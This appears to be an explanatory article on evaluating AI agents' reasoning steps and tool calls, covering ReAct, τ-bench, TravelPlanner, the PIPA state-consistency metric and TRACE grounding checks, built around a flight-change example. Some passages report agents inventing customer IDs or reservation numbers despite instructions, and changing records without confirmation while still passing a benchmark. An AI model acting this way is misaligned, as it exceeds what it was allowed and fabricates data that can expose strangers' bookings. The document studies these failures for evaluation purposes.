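# Checking an AI agent's thoughts and tool calls against the user's requests and its own earlier steps

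## What an agent does between replies, and what each step is compared with

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by writing out its reasoning, calling software tools and replying to a user. For example, an airline's agent reads a customer's message, looks up the booking, searches for flights and then answers. The customer sees only the answer. To judge whether the work behind it was sound, evaluators read the trajectory, which is the full ordered record of the task. They check whether each step agrees with what the user requested and with what the agent has already said, done and learned.

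### Thought, call, observation

Most agents of this kind follow a pattern that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) named for its mix of reasoning and acting. The agent writes a thought, which is ordinary text about what to do next. It then makes a tool call, a request to a software function that contains the tool's name and some arguments, such as a date or an order number. The tool returns an observation, which the agent reads. The agent repeats these steps until it has enough information to reply. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does up to its reply.

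Yao and colleagues describe the agent as choosing from an enlarged set of actions, A ∪ L, where A holds the actions that interact with the outside world and L holds all possible text. An action from A returns an observation. A thought, which comes from L, returns nothing and only adds to the context, the text that the model reads before it picks its next action. A false thought therefore does no harm until a later call draws on it, and no tool returns an error message about it.

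In these experiments, search eliminated failures caused by made-up facts or reasoning, but not those caused by faulty reasoning. The 200 hand-labelled trajectories came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages. Made-up facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model could only reason, and none when it could also search. Faulty reasoning, which included loops where the model repeated its previous thoughts and actions, accounted for 16% of failures without search and 47% with it.

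Researchers disagree about whether the thoughts themselves improve performance. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces ReAct's gains on AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, to close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, and finds that interleaving thoughts with actions contributed nothing there. If that is true even some of the time, a thought's position just before a tool call is weak evidence that it produced the call, so evaluators have to compare the two.

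### A traveller moves a flight

For example, a traveller asks an airline's agent to move reservation K4T9ZB to 20 May, keep their one checked bag, pay with their travel certificate, and spend at most $100 extra. This airline accepts certificates for changes. The agent works as follows.

| Row | Thought | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The route and the old fare come first. | get_reservation (id: K4T9ZB) | Boston to Denver, 17 May, one passenger, one checked bag, fare $210 |
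| 2 | Same route, new date. | search_flights (from: Boston, to: Denver, date: 20 May) | Flight 212 at 08:10, $285; flight 348 at 15:40, $340; one checked bag included on both |
| 3 | Flight 212 costs $75 more and flight 348 costs $130 more, so only 212 fits the limit. Does the certificate cover $75? | get_certificates (id: K4T9ZB) | Certificate C881, value $120 |
| 4 | It does. Get the traveller's confirmation before changing anything. | none | none |
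| 5 | The traveller agreed to flight 212. Keep the bag and charge $75 to C881. | change_flight (id: K4T9ZB, flight: 212, date: 20 May, bags: 1, payment: C881, amount: $75) | Flight changed; $45 left on C881 |

Rows 1 to 4 are the first turn, which ends when the agent offers flight 212 for $75 from the certificate, bag included, and asks for a yes or no. The traveller says yes. Row 5 is the second turn, which ends with a short confirmation. Every step agrees with everything before it.

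Papers differ in how they count these steps. There are five if a thought and its call count as one step, and nine if the five thoughts and four calls are scored separately.

### The judge and its reference material

String matching does not work for thoughts, because a thought can agree with the user's message and share hardly a word with it, as "Same route, new date" does with the traveller's message. Evaluators therefore use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score another model's output. The prompt contains the step, the material to compare it with, and a question, and the judge returns a verdict. *PIPA* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a protocol that scores an agent stage by stage, uses narrow yes-or-no questions because earlier work had found that they give steadier results than broad ones.

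A judge can use only what its prompt contains, plus whatever it absorbed in training. The choice of reference material thus fixes which errors it has any chance of catching. There are three main candidates: the user's requests, the agent's own earlier thoughts and calls, and the tool outputs. (The agent's replies count among the things it has already said.)

In row 3, a judge with only the traveller's message can confirm that $75 is under $100 but can't tell whether the agent made the $75 up. To check the figure, the judge needs the tool outputs in rows 1 and 2, since 285 minus 210 is 75. Evaluators call a value grounded when they can trace it to, or derive it from, something the user said or a tool returned earlier.

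Checking a step only against tool outputs misses a different kind of error. If the agent had booked flight 348, the search result would have supported the flight number, the time and the fare, and only a comparison with the traveller's limit would have shown that the booking was wrong.

The agent's earlier steps are the riskiest of the three references because they may be wrong themselves. Suppose the agent writes the wrong date, "21 May", in row 2 and then searches, offers and books for that date. Each later step agrees with the one before it, so a judge that compares only neighbouring steps passes everything after the first mistake. But a judge that ignores earlier steps can miss errors too. In row 4 the agent decides to get confirmation. If it then changed the flight without asking, a judge could detect the lapse only by comparing the change with the agent's thought in row 4. The traveller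 never asked for confirmation, so neither their message nor any tool output would show a conflict.

### From dialogue states to free text

Spoken-dialogue systems, such as telephone booking lines, kept track of what users wanted before language models existed. They recorded the caller's goal in a kind of form, with fields for destination, date and so on, and updated it after each utterance. Researchers call this dialogue state tracking. Speech recognition was poor, so a system could rarely be certain of what it had heard. In 2007 Jason Williams and Steve Young modelled such a dialogue as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the system cannot observe the true state, here including what the caller wants, and has to act on probabilities. If the system gives "the twentieth" a probability of 0.7 and "the twelfth" 0.3, asking again may be better than booking.

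Kim and colleagues build on that model and accept either a structured form or plain-language reasoning as the agent's state. In agents that follow the ReAct pattern, thoughts have largely replaced the form. Row 5 restates the flight, the bag and the payment, which an older system would have stored in separate fields.

An evaluator can check a form field by field against a correct copy, which is how slot-based scoring works. The change from forms to thoughts removes this option, because a thought has no fields. Row 2, for example, leaves out the bag, but this is not an error because a search for flights does not depend on it.

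### Two test environments

Much of the evidence on these checks comes from two benchmarks that differ in who plays the user, which tools the agent can use and what counts as success.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, following a hidden instruction that gives it an identity, a request and some preferences. It sees the agent's replies but not its tool calls. The agent has a policy document and a set of tools, 15 for the shop and 13 for the airline. Some tools read the database and others change it. There are 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

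An agent succeeds if the final database matches the one correct end state that the annotators recorded and its replies contain any facts the task requires, such as a refund amount. This fixed rule is quick to apply and needs no judge, because the team wrote each instruction so that only one end state satisfies it. But the rule doesn't check the steps the agent took. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can break policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass.

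The simulated customer is a weak point of the set-up, though how weak depends on the measure. Kim and colleagues read 50 airline conversations and found 11 in which the simulator, here gpt-4o, strayed from its instruction, for example by leaving out details. The τ-bench team looked only at failed conversations and blamed the simulator for at most 4% of them. Both findings can be true because many departures do not make the task fail. A check on the agent's steps has to compare them with what the simulator wrote, since the agent never sees the hidden instruction.

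A later version of the benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), gives the simulated user tools as well, so the agent gets some of its information from the user's reports. Sierra, the company behind the series, released *𝜏³-Bench* in March 2026, correcting many of the older tasks and adding a banking domain and voice calls. The best model in the original paper, gpt-4o, solved 35% of the airline tasks. By the 2026 release, Sierra reported a score of about 85% for text agents with reasoning in its comparison of text with voice.

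*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has no simulated user. It gives the agent one written query for a trip of three, five or seven days. The agent has six search tools, covering cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation, and a notebook tool for storing what it finds. It then has to deliver a complete plan. Scripts test the plan against the constraints in the query, such as a budget or a ban on flying, and against eight common-sense constraints, one of which forbids visiting the same restaurant twice. A plan succeeds only if it meets every constraint. In early 2024, GPT-4-Turbo satisfied 63% of the individual common-sense constraints on the test set, but it met all eight in 2% of its plans and every constraint in 0.6%.

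Kim and colleagues found that gpt-4o took about 19 steps in TravelPlanner's single turn, but about eight turns with roughly one internal step each on τ-bench's airline tasks. In τ-bench, the customer may object to a mistake in their next message, while TravelPlanner has no one to object. A later travel benchmark, *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), covers both situations, with single-turn tasks and conversations in which the agent has to draw out the user's unstated preferences. It also includes a group of unsolvable tasks.

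### Four things the check is easy to confuse with

In the agent literature, "consistency" often means that an agent does the same thing every time. τ-bench measures this kind of consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task. If the agent succeeds in c out of n runs, the estimated pass^k for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k runs from n. For example, six successes in eight runs give a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 0.54. On the shop tasks, gpt-4o succeeded in more than 60% of single runs, but its pass^8 was under 25%.

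The phrase "step consistency" can mean repeatability. In *IntentCUA*, Lee, Chun and colleagues (2026) had their system plan each of 286 computer tasks five times, and counted a unit of the plan as consistent if its steps were nearly the same all five times. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) test whether an agent behaves the same way when a task is reworded without changing its meaning, in *Consistency as a Testable Property*. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung use "consistency" to mean keeping to one choice, delaying a reward, over 20 steps. They also counted statements for and against waiting within a single rationale, which is much closer to the check described here.

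An agent that leaves out the traveller's bag in all eight runs is repeatable, but its actions are inconsistent with the request every time. Repeatability does not imply competence either. The agent with the lowest accuracy (21.3%) in the table on Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks also has the highest outcome consistency (0.72).

Whether a statement is true is separate from whether it agrees with the record. If the search tool returns an outdated fare of $285 and the real fare is $310, the thought in row 3 agrees with the whole record but is false. A statement can also be true but ungrounded, as when an agent states a correct baggage rule that no tool returned.

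A call can match the traveller's request and still break company policy, as the one in row 5 would. It charges a certificate, but τ-bench's airline policy requires a customer who changes flights to name a gift card or a credit card for the payment. A judge that never sees the policy could also mark a correct refusal as a failure to follow the user's request.

Task success does not show that every step was consistent. An agent may write "21 May" in a thought but pass 20 May to the tool, leaving the database correct even though the thought and the tool call have different dates. In the HotpotQA sample of Yao and colleagues, 6% of the search-equipped model's correct answers relied on made-up reasoning or facts. Failure does not prove that a step was bad either. If the simulated customer forgets to mention the bag, an agent that leaves it out has contradicted nothing it was told, but it still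 fails the database test. Sometimes the test itself is wrong. Princeton HAL lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having known faults, and in some of them the answer key contradicts the airline's policy.

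## State consistency: the definition, the scoring prompt and the first results

State consistency is the share of an agent's thoughts and tool calls that a judge rates as consistent with the user's requests and with earlier steps. Kim and colleagues introduced it in May 2025 as one of the five measures in PIPA. The other four are tool efficiency, which depends on how many calls fail; observation alignment, which covers the flights, products and other database entries that the agent mentions in its replies; policy alignment, which covers the company's rules; and task completion, which uses each benchmark's own test.

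Together, the five are meant to estimate how satisfied a user would be. That goal comes from PARADISE, a framework that Marilyn Walker and colleagues published in 1997 for evaluating spoken-dialogue systems. Kim and colleagues argue that users experience the whole conversation and care about more than its result. They score the intermediate steps separately because errors accumulate there. A misread request in one turn can spoil everything that follows.

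The work later appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *AURA* (Agent-User inteRaction Assessment). Its abstract no longer mentions the partially observable Markov decision process, but is otherwise close to the original and gives no new numbers. The formula, prompt and numbers below come from the May 2025 version.

### The formula

For a conversation of T turns, the score is

state consistency = [ Σₜ Σₖ IsConsistent(Sₜᵏ, Hₜ) ] / Σₜ Mₜ

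Sₜᵏ is the k-th intermediate state in turn t, either a single thought or tool call, and Mₜ is the number of such states in that turn. Hₜ is the visible conversation, made up of all earlier user messages and agent replies plus the user's current message. IsConsistent is the judge's verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The evaluator adds up the verdicts from all turns and divides by the total number of states.

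In the flight change described earlier, the first turn has seven states (four thoughts and three calls) and the second has two. All nine agree with the record, so the score is 1. Suppose that in row 5 the agent had written "Keep the bag" and then passed "bags: 0" to the tool. The call would fail the check, the other eight states would pass, and the score would be 8/9, or about 0.89.

The formula gives no value for a conversation in which the agent has no intermediate states, because the denominator is zero. This was probably the usual case for two of the models below.

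### The scoring prompt

Kim and colleagues used llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. Its prompt lists three criteria, with two questions under each.

- **The user's request.** Does the state reflect what the user asked for, and does it stay faithful to it?
- **Previous states.** Does it fit the earlier thoughts and calls without contradicting them or leaving out anything essential, and does it follow logically from them?
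- **Accuracy.** Is it free of invented or irrelevant material, and does it correctly represent the data mentioned so far?

A state scores 1 only if nothing is wrong with it. Any contradiction, factual error or missing critical detail makes it 0.

PIPA favors narrow questions, but this prompt asks six questions and allows only one binary answer. An example from the paper's appendix shows the drawback. A customer asks how many t-shirt options the shop has. The agent writes that it can list the product types and then count the t-shirts. It then calls the tool for order details, with the order number #W0000000.

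Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because the customer was asking about what was in the shop, not about an order. But the call also contradicts the thought just before it and includes an order number the customer never gave. A judge that detected only one of these faults would return the same 0 as a judge that detected all three. A developer reading the score would not know whether to work on the agent's choice of tools, the link between its thoughts and its calls, or its tendency to fill in missing values.

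The score also does not reflect how serious an error is. An irrelevant remark in a thought or a booking for the wrong day can make a state fail the accuracy criterion, and either failure lowers the total by the same amount.

### What the judge has to compare with

Under the formula, the judge compares a state only with the visible conversation, but the prompt also has it use the agent's earlier thoughts and calls. The published scores came from the prompt, so they measure consistency with more material than the formula includes. In the flight example, a judge strictly following the formula could not use the thought in row 4 about getting confirmation, because that thought is not part of the visible conversation.

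The scoring prompt has one slot for the dialogue, which holds user and agent messages, and another for the states, each of which is a thought or an API call. It has no slot for tool outputs. The judge therefore has to look for invented data without seeing the main source of real data, and it can check a figure only if the user, a reply or another thought has already mentioned it.

In row 3 of the flight example, the judge cannot check the $75. By the second turn the problem is harder to spot, because the agent has already quoted $75 to the traveller. The $75 charge in row 5 therefore agrees with the record, even if the agent made the number up.

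An evaluator could fix this by adding the observations to the prompt, but this would make the input much longer. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) includes observations in its evaluation, which centers on consistency between what an agent observes, what it communicates and what it executes.

Kim and colleagues also have the judge score the states of a turn together in one request, arguing that grouping does no harm when the questions are simple yes-or-no ones. They cite *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which used checklists to make judges agree more often. That work concerns generated text, and whether the result carries over to agent steps, where one state depends on another, is an open question.

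If each group holds the states of a single turn, as the paper's notation indicates, the judge scoring row 5 is given only the replies that resulted from the thoughts in rows 1 to 4, not the thoughts themselves. Because states are grouped, the judge also has later states when it scores earlier ones. This may help, for instance when a later thought explains an odd call, or it may lead the judge to excuse a mistake that the agent later built on.

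### Errors that PIPA files under other headings

Two more failures in the appendix look like inconsistent steps, yet Kim and colleagues use them to illustrate other measures.

In one, the agent asks for a user ID and the customer gives it. The agent then tries to book a flight with the payment ID credit_card_123456. The tool returns an error because no such payment method exists, and the customer, when asked, wants to pay with two certificates. The team files this under tool efficiency. (Their commentary adds that the agent guessed the user ID as well, though in the printed exchange the customer had just supplied it.)

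Tool efficiency is (C_T − C_F)/(C_T + C_F), where C_T is the number of tool calls and C_F the number of failed attempts. With ten calls and two failures, it is 8/12, or 0.67. The guessed card lowers this score only because the invented ID didn't match a real card and the tool rejected the call. An agent with no failed calls scores 1 whether it made five calls or fifty, although the team meant the formula to discourage unnecessary calls.

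State consistency could in principle catch the guess, since the prompt forbids invented information. Without tool outputs, though, a payment ID the agent made up looks the same as one it read in the customer's profile.

In the other failure, a customer asks for a refund to a certificate, and the agent replies that it has refunded a gift card. This counts against observation alignment because the error is in a reply. If the agent had also named the gift card in its tool call, that call would have failed on state consistency too, and the mix-up would have lowered two of the five measures. If only the reply was wrong, the state consistency score would not change, so an agent can score high on state consistency even when its replies contradict the user.

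### Three ways to add up the verdicts

Once the judge has returned a verdict for every state, the evaluator has to choose how to combine the verdicts. PIPA pools them, counting every state equally regardless of which turn it belongs to. An evaluator could instead calculate the share of consistent states in each turn and average those shares, or give a conversation a score of 1 only if every state passes.

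If a conversation has three turns with 1, 4 and 1 states, and one state in the second turn fails, the pooled score is 5/6, or 0.83. The mean of the turn scores is (1 + 3/4 + 1)/3, or 0.92. The all-correct score is 0.

If the failure is in the opening turn instead, the pooled score is still 0.83 and the all-correct score is still 0, but the mean of the turns drops to (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Averaging by turn gives the only state in a short turn four times the weight of a state in the long one. This suits an evaluator who treats a turn as the unit a customer experiences, but it makes the score change sharply when turns are short, and it needs a rule for turns with no states. Kim and colleagues use both methods in PIPA, pooling for state consistency and averaging by turn for observation alignment, so the two scores are calculated differently even though both run from 0 to 1.

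An all-correct score is the natural choice when one wrong booking is expensive, but it can be far lower than the pooled score. If an agent gets 95% of its states right and its errors are independent, the chance that all 20 states in a trajectory are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If errors cluster so that 5% of trajectories are wrong in every state and the rest have no errors, 95% of trajectories are fully consistent. If instead every trajectory has exactly one bad state out of 20, none are fully consistent. Both cases have a pooled score of 0.95, as does the independent case. An evaluator who wants to know how often an agent gets through a task without an error has to count the fully consistent trajectories directly.

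Inconsistent states are likely to cluster because later steps reuse earlier ones. In the "21 May" example, a judge may mark every state that contains the wrong date, or only the state where it first appears, depending on how it reads the instruction about previous states. One slip can therefore count against a single state or most of the trajectory.

### Results from nine older models

Kim and colleagues tested five proprietary and four open models on 180 TravelPlanner queries, 50 τ-bench airline tasks and 115 τ-bench shop tasks. All nine models are now old, so the figures are useful for showing how the measure behaves rather than what agents can do. The best model on the airline tasks, sonnet-3.5 (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet), completed 46% of them. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* has since listed an agent at 83.1%, on a version of the benchmark without the faulty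 tasks.

On TravelPlanner, every model's steps scored between 0.87 and 0.99 for state consistency, but almost all of the plans were wrong, with task completion at 0.00 or 0.01.

Part of the gap arises because small failure rates add up over the 13 to 19 steps that agents took on average to answer a query. If each step counts as one state and errors are independent, gpt-4o's 0.98 over about 19 steps would leave 69% of its trajectories fully consistent, and mistral-large's 0.87 over 14 steps would leave 14%. But 69% is still far above 1%, so most of the failed plans must have gone wrong in ways that the judge did not mark. The missing tool outputs are a plausible reason. A search for flights between the two cities in the query agrees with the query almost by definition. Mistakes that make a plan fail, such as a wrong price or a repeated restaurant, often show up only when one compares the plan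 with the search results or with itself.

Scores on τ-bench were lower and varied far more, from 0.23 to 0.80. The table lists them with task completion and a rough count of the steps each score is based on. The count is the number of conversations times the average turns per conversation times the average steps per turn.

| Agent | Airline: state consistency | Airline: task completion | Airline: steps, estimated | Shop: state consistency | Shop: task completion | Shop: steps, estimated |
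|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sonnet-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 320 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1,020 |
| gpt-4o | 0.58 | 0.42 | 360 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 930 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.56 | 0.08 | 360 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 1,070 |
| gemini-1.5-flash | 0.55 | 0.32 | 70 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 340 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.26 | 350 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 1,050 |
| llama-3.3-70B | 0.38 | 0.30 | 490 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 970 |
| qwen2.5-72B | 0.35 | 0.20 | 37 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 20 |
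| mistral-large | 0.31 | 0.26 | 260 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 980 |
| mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 0.28 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 19 |

The two measures are loosely related. Across the nine agents, the correlation between them is about 0.46 on the airline tasks and 0.45 on the shop tasks, and sonnet-3.5 scores highest on both measures in both domains. Below it, the two rankings differ. On the airline tasks, gpt-3.5-turbo has the third-highest consistency and the lowest completion. On the shop tasks, gemini-1.5-flash is second on consistency and second to last on completion. The airline completion figures are also unreliable because Princeton HAL lists nearly half of those tasks as faulty.

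State consistency scores are hard to compare across benchmarks, although Kim and colleagues present such comparison as one of PIPA's advantages. A TravelPlanner trajectory is one turn, so a judge that scores by turn reads 13 or more steps at once against a single, fixed user message. On τ-bench it typically reads about one step against a growing conversation that contains several requests. The gap between 0.98 and 0.58 for gpt-4o could come from the agent, the number of steps judged at once or the amount of material to contradict, and the experiment can't separate the three.

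### Scores that rest on a handful of steps

Mixtral-8x7B and qwen2.5-72B took far fewer steps per turn than most agents, which averaged between 0.6 and 1.3. On the airline tasks, mixtral-8x7B averaged 18 turns per conversation but only 0.01 steps per turn, or about nine steps in total across all 50 conversations. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 0.04 steps per turn on the airline tasks and 0.01 on the shop tasks.

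These estimates are crude because 0.01 is rounded and could stand for anything from 0.005 to 0.015. The true total for mixtral-8x7B might be 5 or 13. The number of states could also be up to twice the number of steps, if each step contained both a thought and a call. Even allowing for this, the score is unreliable. With nine independent verdicts, an observed share of 0.25 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6, whereas gpt-4o's 0.58 on the same tasks has a margin of about 0.05 either way. Most of mixtral-8x7B's conversations must also have had no steps, and the formula is undefined for those. Leaving them out would give a very different average from counting them as zero.

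The step counts also look odd. Qwen2.5-72B completed 38% of the shop tasks, about 44, with only some 20 recorded steps in total, yet an agent can hardly find and change an order without calling a tool. The count may miss some calls, for example because the agent wrote them in a format that the software did not recognise as a step. If so, the low scores of both models reflect logging more than reasoning, and ranking them against the other models would be unwise.

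The remaining agents have enough steps in total, but the steps are unevenly spread across turns. On the airline tasks, gpt-4o averaged 0.93 steps per turn, with a standard deviation of 1.71, so many turns must have had no steps and a few must have had several. Those few turns account for most of the score when steps are pooled.

### Repeated runs and mixed agents

The main results don't include any measure of spread, but a follow-up experiment gives some idea of it. Kim and colleagues ran three of the open models five times each on the airline tasks. State consistency was 0.463 ± 0.055 for llama-3.3-70B, 0.403 ± 0.021 for qwen2.5-72B and 0.383 ± 0.038 for mistral-large.

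All three averages are 0.05 to 0.08 higher than in the main table, which is more than the spread between repeated runs. But the team had changed the set-up, using compressed versions of the models to save time and replacing gpt-4o with llama-3.3-70B as the simulated customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's shop tasks can differ by up to nine percentage points depending on which model plays the user. A similar effect on state consistency would explain the increase. Either way, a difference of a few hundredths between agents in the main table is weak evidence that one is more consistent than the other. The three models kept the same order on state consistency, but on task completion llama-3.3-70B went from best to worst.

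The follow-up tested whether two models could do better than one. One model handled the thoughts and tool calls, and then the same model or another wrote the reply. The three models give nine combinations.

| Thoughts and calls | Replies | State consistency | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-3.3-70B | llama-3.3-70B | 0.463 | 0.263 |
| llama-3.3-70B | mistral-large | 0.452 | 0.238 |
| llama-3.3-70B | qwen2.5-72B | 0.447 | 0.272 |
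| mistral-large | llama-3.3-70B | 0.446 | 0.333 |
| mistral-large | qwen2.5-72B | 0.423 | 0.367 |
| mistral-large | mistral-large | 0.383 | 0.358 |
| qwen2.5-72B | mistral-large | 0.417 | 0.336 |
| qwen2.5-72B | llama-3.3-70B | 0.404 | 0.361 |
| qwen2.5-72B | qwen2.5-72B | 0.403 | 0.329 |

Kim and colleagues highlight a pairing in which qwen2.5-72B does the thinking and llama-3.3-70B writes the replies. Compared with llama-3.3-70B alone, the pairing raised task completion from 0.263 to 0.361, while the average of the five PIPA measures barely changed, from 0.628 to 0.624. They take this as a sign that carefully dividing the work between models could help.

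The table is less encouraging for state consistency, which tended to be higher in combinations with lower completion rates. The three combinations in which llama-3.3-70B produced the thoughts have the three highest consistency scores and the three lowest completion rates, and the correlation across all nine combinations is about −0.78. The nine combinations aren't independent observations, because they reuse the same three models, and the differences in consistency are small compared with the spread between runs. Still, the pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if better steps led to better results. One possible explanation is that the judge was also llama-3.3-70B and may have given higher scores to thoughts written in its own style. That can't fully explain the pattern, because in the main experiment the same judge rated sonnet-3.5 twice as high as llama-3.3-70B.

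The team also had all three models produce an output at each step, and the judge kept the one with the highest average over the PIPA measures other than task completion. State consistency rose to 0.469, only 0.006 above llama-3.3-70B on its own, even though the same model did the selecting and the scoring. Task completion was 0.334, in the middle of the range.

### Simulated users who depart from their instructions

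Kim and colleagues found that the simulated customer strayed from its instruction in 22% of the airline conversations they read, and they sort these departures into four kinds. Some customers failed to pursue a goal, for example by not speaking up when the agent ignored a request for particular seats. Some contradicted their instruction. Others left out details or raised them in the wrong order, and a few misunderstood the instruction, for example by not realising that the name in it was also the user ID.

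A detail that the customer forgets to mention can lower the completion score but, rightly, not the consistency score. Contradictions are harder to score. One simulated customer was supposed to have forgotten their reservation number and at first said so, but began inventing numbers when the agent insisted. A call with an invented number matches the customer's latest message but conflicts with their earlier statement that they didn't know the number. The judge has to choose which message to check the call against, and the prompt has no rule for choosing.

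The team tried to detect these lapses with an LLM judge, but it missed many, so they looked for them by hand.

### The human study

Kim and colleagues asked 16 graduate-level participants to compare six pairs of conversations each, three from the airline tasks and three from the shop tasks, which gave 48 judgments per domain. Each pair showed two agents working on the same user goal, and the participant chose the more satisfactory conversation or declared no preference. After the team left out the "no preference" answers, the rest differed significantly from an even split in both domains (p < 0.05). The significance test assumes that all judgments are independent, which is doubtful because each participant supplied three per domain.

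In the airline pairs, participants compared gpt-4o-mini with mistral-large. Both agents completed 26% of the tasks, but gpt-4o-mini averaged 0.64 over the five PIPA measures and mistral-large averaged 0.56. Participants tended to prefer gpt-4o-mini. In the shop pairs, they compared llama-3.3-70B with gemini-1.5-flash. Both averaged 0.64, but llama-3.3-70B completed 36% of the tasks and gemini-1.5-flash completed 15%. Participants tended to prefer llama-3.3-70B. The team concludes that task completion and the PIPA measures each capture part of user satisfaction.

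The study tests the average of all five measures, including task completion, rather than state consistency alone. In the airline pairs, gpt-4o-mini was ahead by 0.18 on state consistency and by 0.21 on observation alignment, which concerns the replies. Participants could read those replies, but their instructions mention only a user goal and two dialogues, not thoughts or tool calls. An inconsistent thought could influence them only if it affected the conversation. When they explained their choices, they most often named conciseness and a completed task.

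The shop pairs come closer to a test of state consistency, and the result counts against the measure. Participants preferred llama-3.3-70B, although it scored 0.32 on state consistency and gemini-1.5-flash scored 0.60. State consistency was the only one of the five measures on which gemini-1.5-flash was ahead.

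## Invented values: tracing every claim and argument to a source

Suppose the traveller had asked to move "my Denver flight" to 20 May without giving a reservation id. The agent writes, "The route and the old fare come first," and calls get_reservation with the id H7M2QD. The thought is harmless, but the agent made up the id. If no booking has that id, the tool returns an error and the agent has wasted a call. If a booking does have it, the agent opens a stranger's booking, and every later step that quotes its route or fare matches a tool output.

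*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript from τ-bench's shop tasks in which an agent similarly invents a customer's details. The simulated customer asks to exchange a camera before giving a name. The agent, Qwen3-8B, looks up a "John Doe" with postcode 12345, finds nobody, and only then gets the customer's details. A version of the model trained to avoid bad calls makes the same lookup but then completes the exchange correctly, so the run counts as a success on the benchmark. The prompt for both agents forbade made-up and placeholder arguments.

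### What counts as grounded

A thought is grounded if every factual claim in it appears in the record up to that point or follows from it. Plans and questions contain no factual claims, so they need no source. Every argument in a tool call needs an earlier source from the user or a tool, and the call must use the value in the same role as that source does. For example, the flight record lists C881 as a certificate, so passing it as a reservation number would be ungrounded even though the string has a source.

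In Microsoft's *VeriTrail*, a method for checking multi-step AI workflows, provenance means the path from a supported output back through the intermediate steps to the source text. In the flight change, the $75 charge in the row 5 call traces back to the thought in row 3, and from there to the fares in rows 1 and 2.

Groundedness covers only part of what researchers call hallucination. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), separates statements that conflict with real-world facts from statements that depart from the user's input. It also defines tool-calling hallucinations, in which an agent fills in parameters incorrectly, omits them or fabricates them. Only fabrication is always a failure of grounding, since a wrong value may have a good source and an omitted one has nothing to trace. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents fabricate values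 when their plan is too unclear or incomplete to supply them. That fits the camera case, where the agent had decided to look up an account before it had anything to look up.

### TRACE and its evidence bank

TRACE is a method for testing thoughts that Kim, Park and colleagues introduced in *Beyond the Final Answer* (2026). (They are a different team from the one behind PIPA.) After each tool call, the evaluator stores a record of the tool, the input and the output. These records make up the evidence bank, and Eₜ stands for its contents after step t. To check step t, an LLM judge reads the thought thₜ alongside Eₜ₋₁, the records from earlier steps, and answers a yes-or-no question, IsGrounded(thₜ, Eₜ₋₁). The value H(sₜ) is 1 if the answer is no and 0 if it is yes. The score for a trajectory of n steps, including the final answer, is the share of ungrounded steps:

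H(T) = [ Σₜ H(sₜ) ] / n

Suppose the traveller approves any change within the limit in the first message, so the agent can finish without asking again. The agent then misreads one value.

| Step | Thought | New record in the bank | H(sₜ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the booking. | Boston to Denver, fare $210 | 0 |
| 2 | Search the same route on 20 May. | Flight 212, $285; flight 348, $340 | 0 |
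| 3 | Flight 212 costs $75 more. Check the certificate. | C881, value $120 | 0 |
| 4 | C881 holds $210, which covers the $75. | Flight changed; $45 left on C881 | 1 |
| 5 | The change is done and $45 is left. | none | 0 |

The score is 1/5, or 0.2. The error was harmless because $120 also covers $75. If the agent had ignored the last output and written that $135 was left, the score would have doubled to 0.4, although the second error follows from the first.

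TRACE tests only thoughts, but the bank stores tool inputs as well as outputs. Suppose the agent calls get_reservation with an invented reservation number, H7M2QD. The number is then stored in the bank, so a later thought that mentions it can be traced to an entry there. To catch invented arguments, an evaluator has to test each input before storing it, or mark it as coming from the agent.

The bank is empty at the first step, so under the formula, a thought that repeats the reservation number from the traveller's message would have no support. The actual prompt avoids this by also giving the judge the user's query and any input files. That is enough for tasks with one query, as in TRACE's main experiments. In a conversation, the judge would also need the later user messages. For example, the thought in row 5 of the original flight change, "The traveller agreed to flight 212", depends on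 the traveller's reply, which no tool returned.

### When background knowledge counts as hallucination

Under TRACE's definition, a thought is a hallucination if it depends on knowledge from the model's training, even if that knowledge is correct. Kim, Park and colleagues say they use this definition because they want to know whether an agent can select and use the right tool, which an agent doesn't show by remembering the answer.

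The reason holds up well on the benchmark used in the TRACE experiments, *GTA*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024). It has 229 human-written queries with images attached, which agents answer with tools for reading text, describing pictures, calculating and searching the web. The GTA team wrote the search questions so that an agent can't rely on memory, for example by asking for a university's rank in a particular year's table. The prompt in the TRACE experiments also required agents to extract everything in an image with a tool and forbade them to calculate anything themselves. An unsourced fact in these experiments therefore usually means that the agent skipped a tool it was supposed to use.

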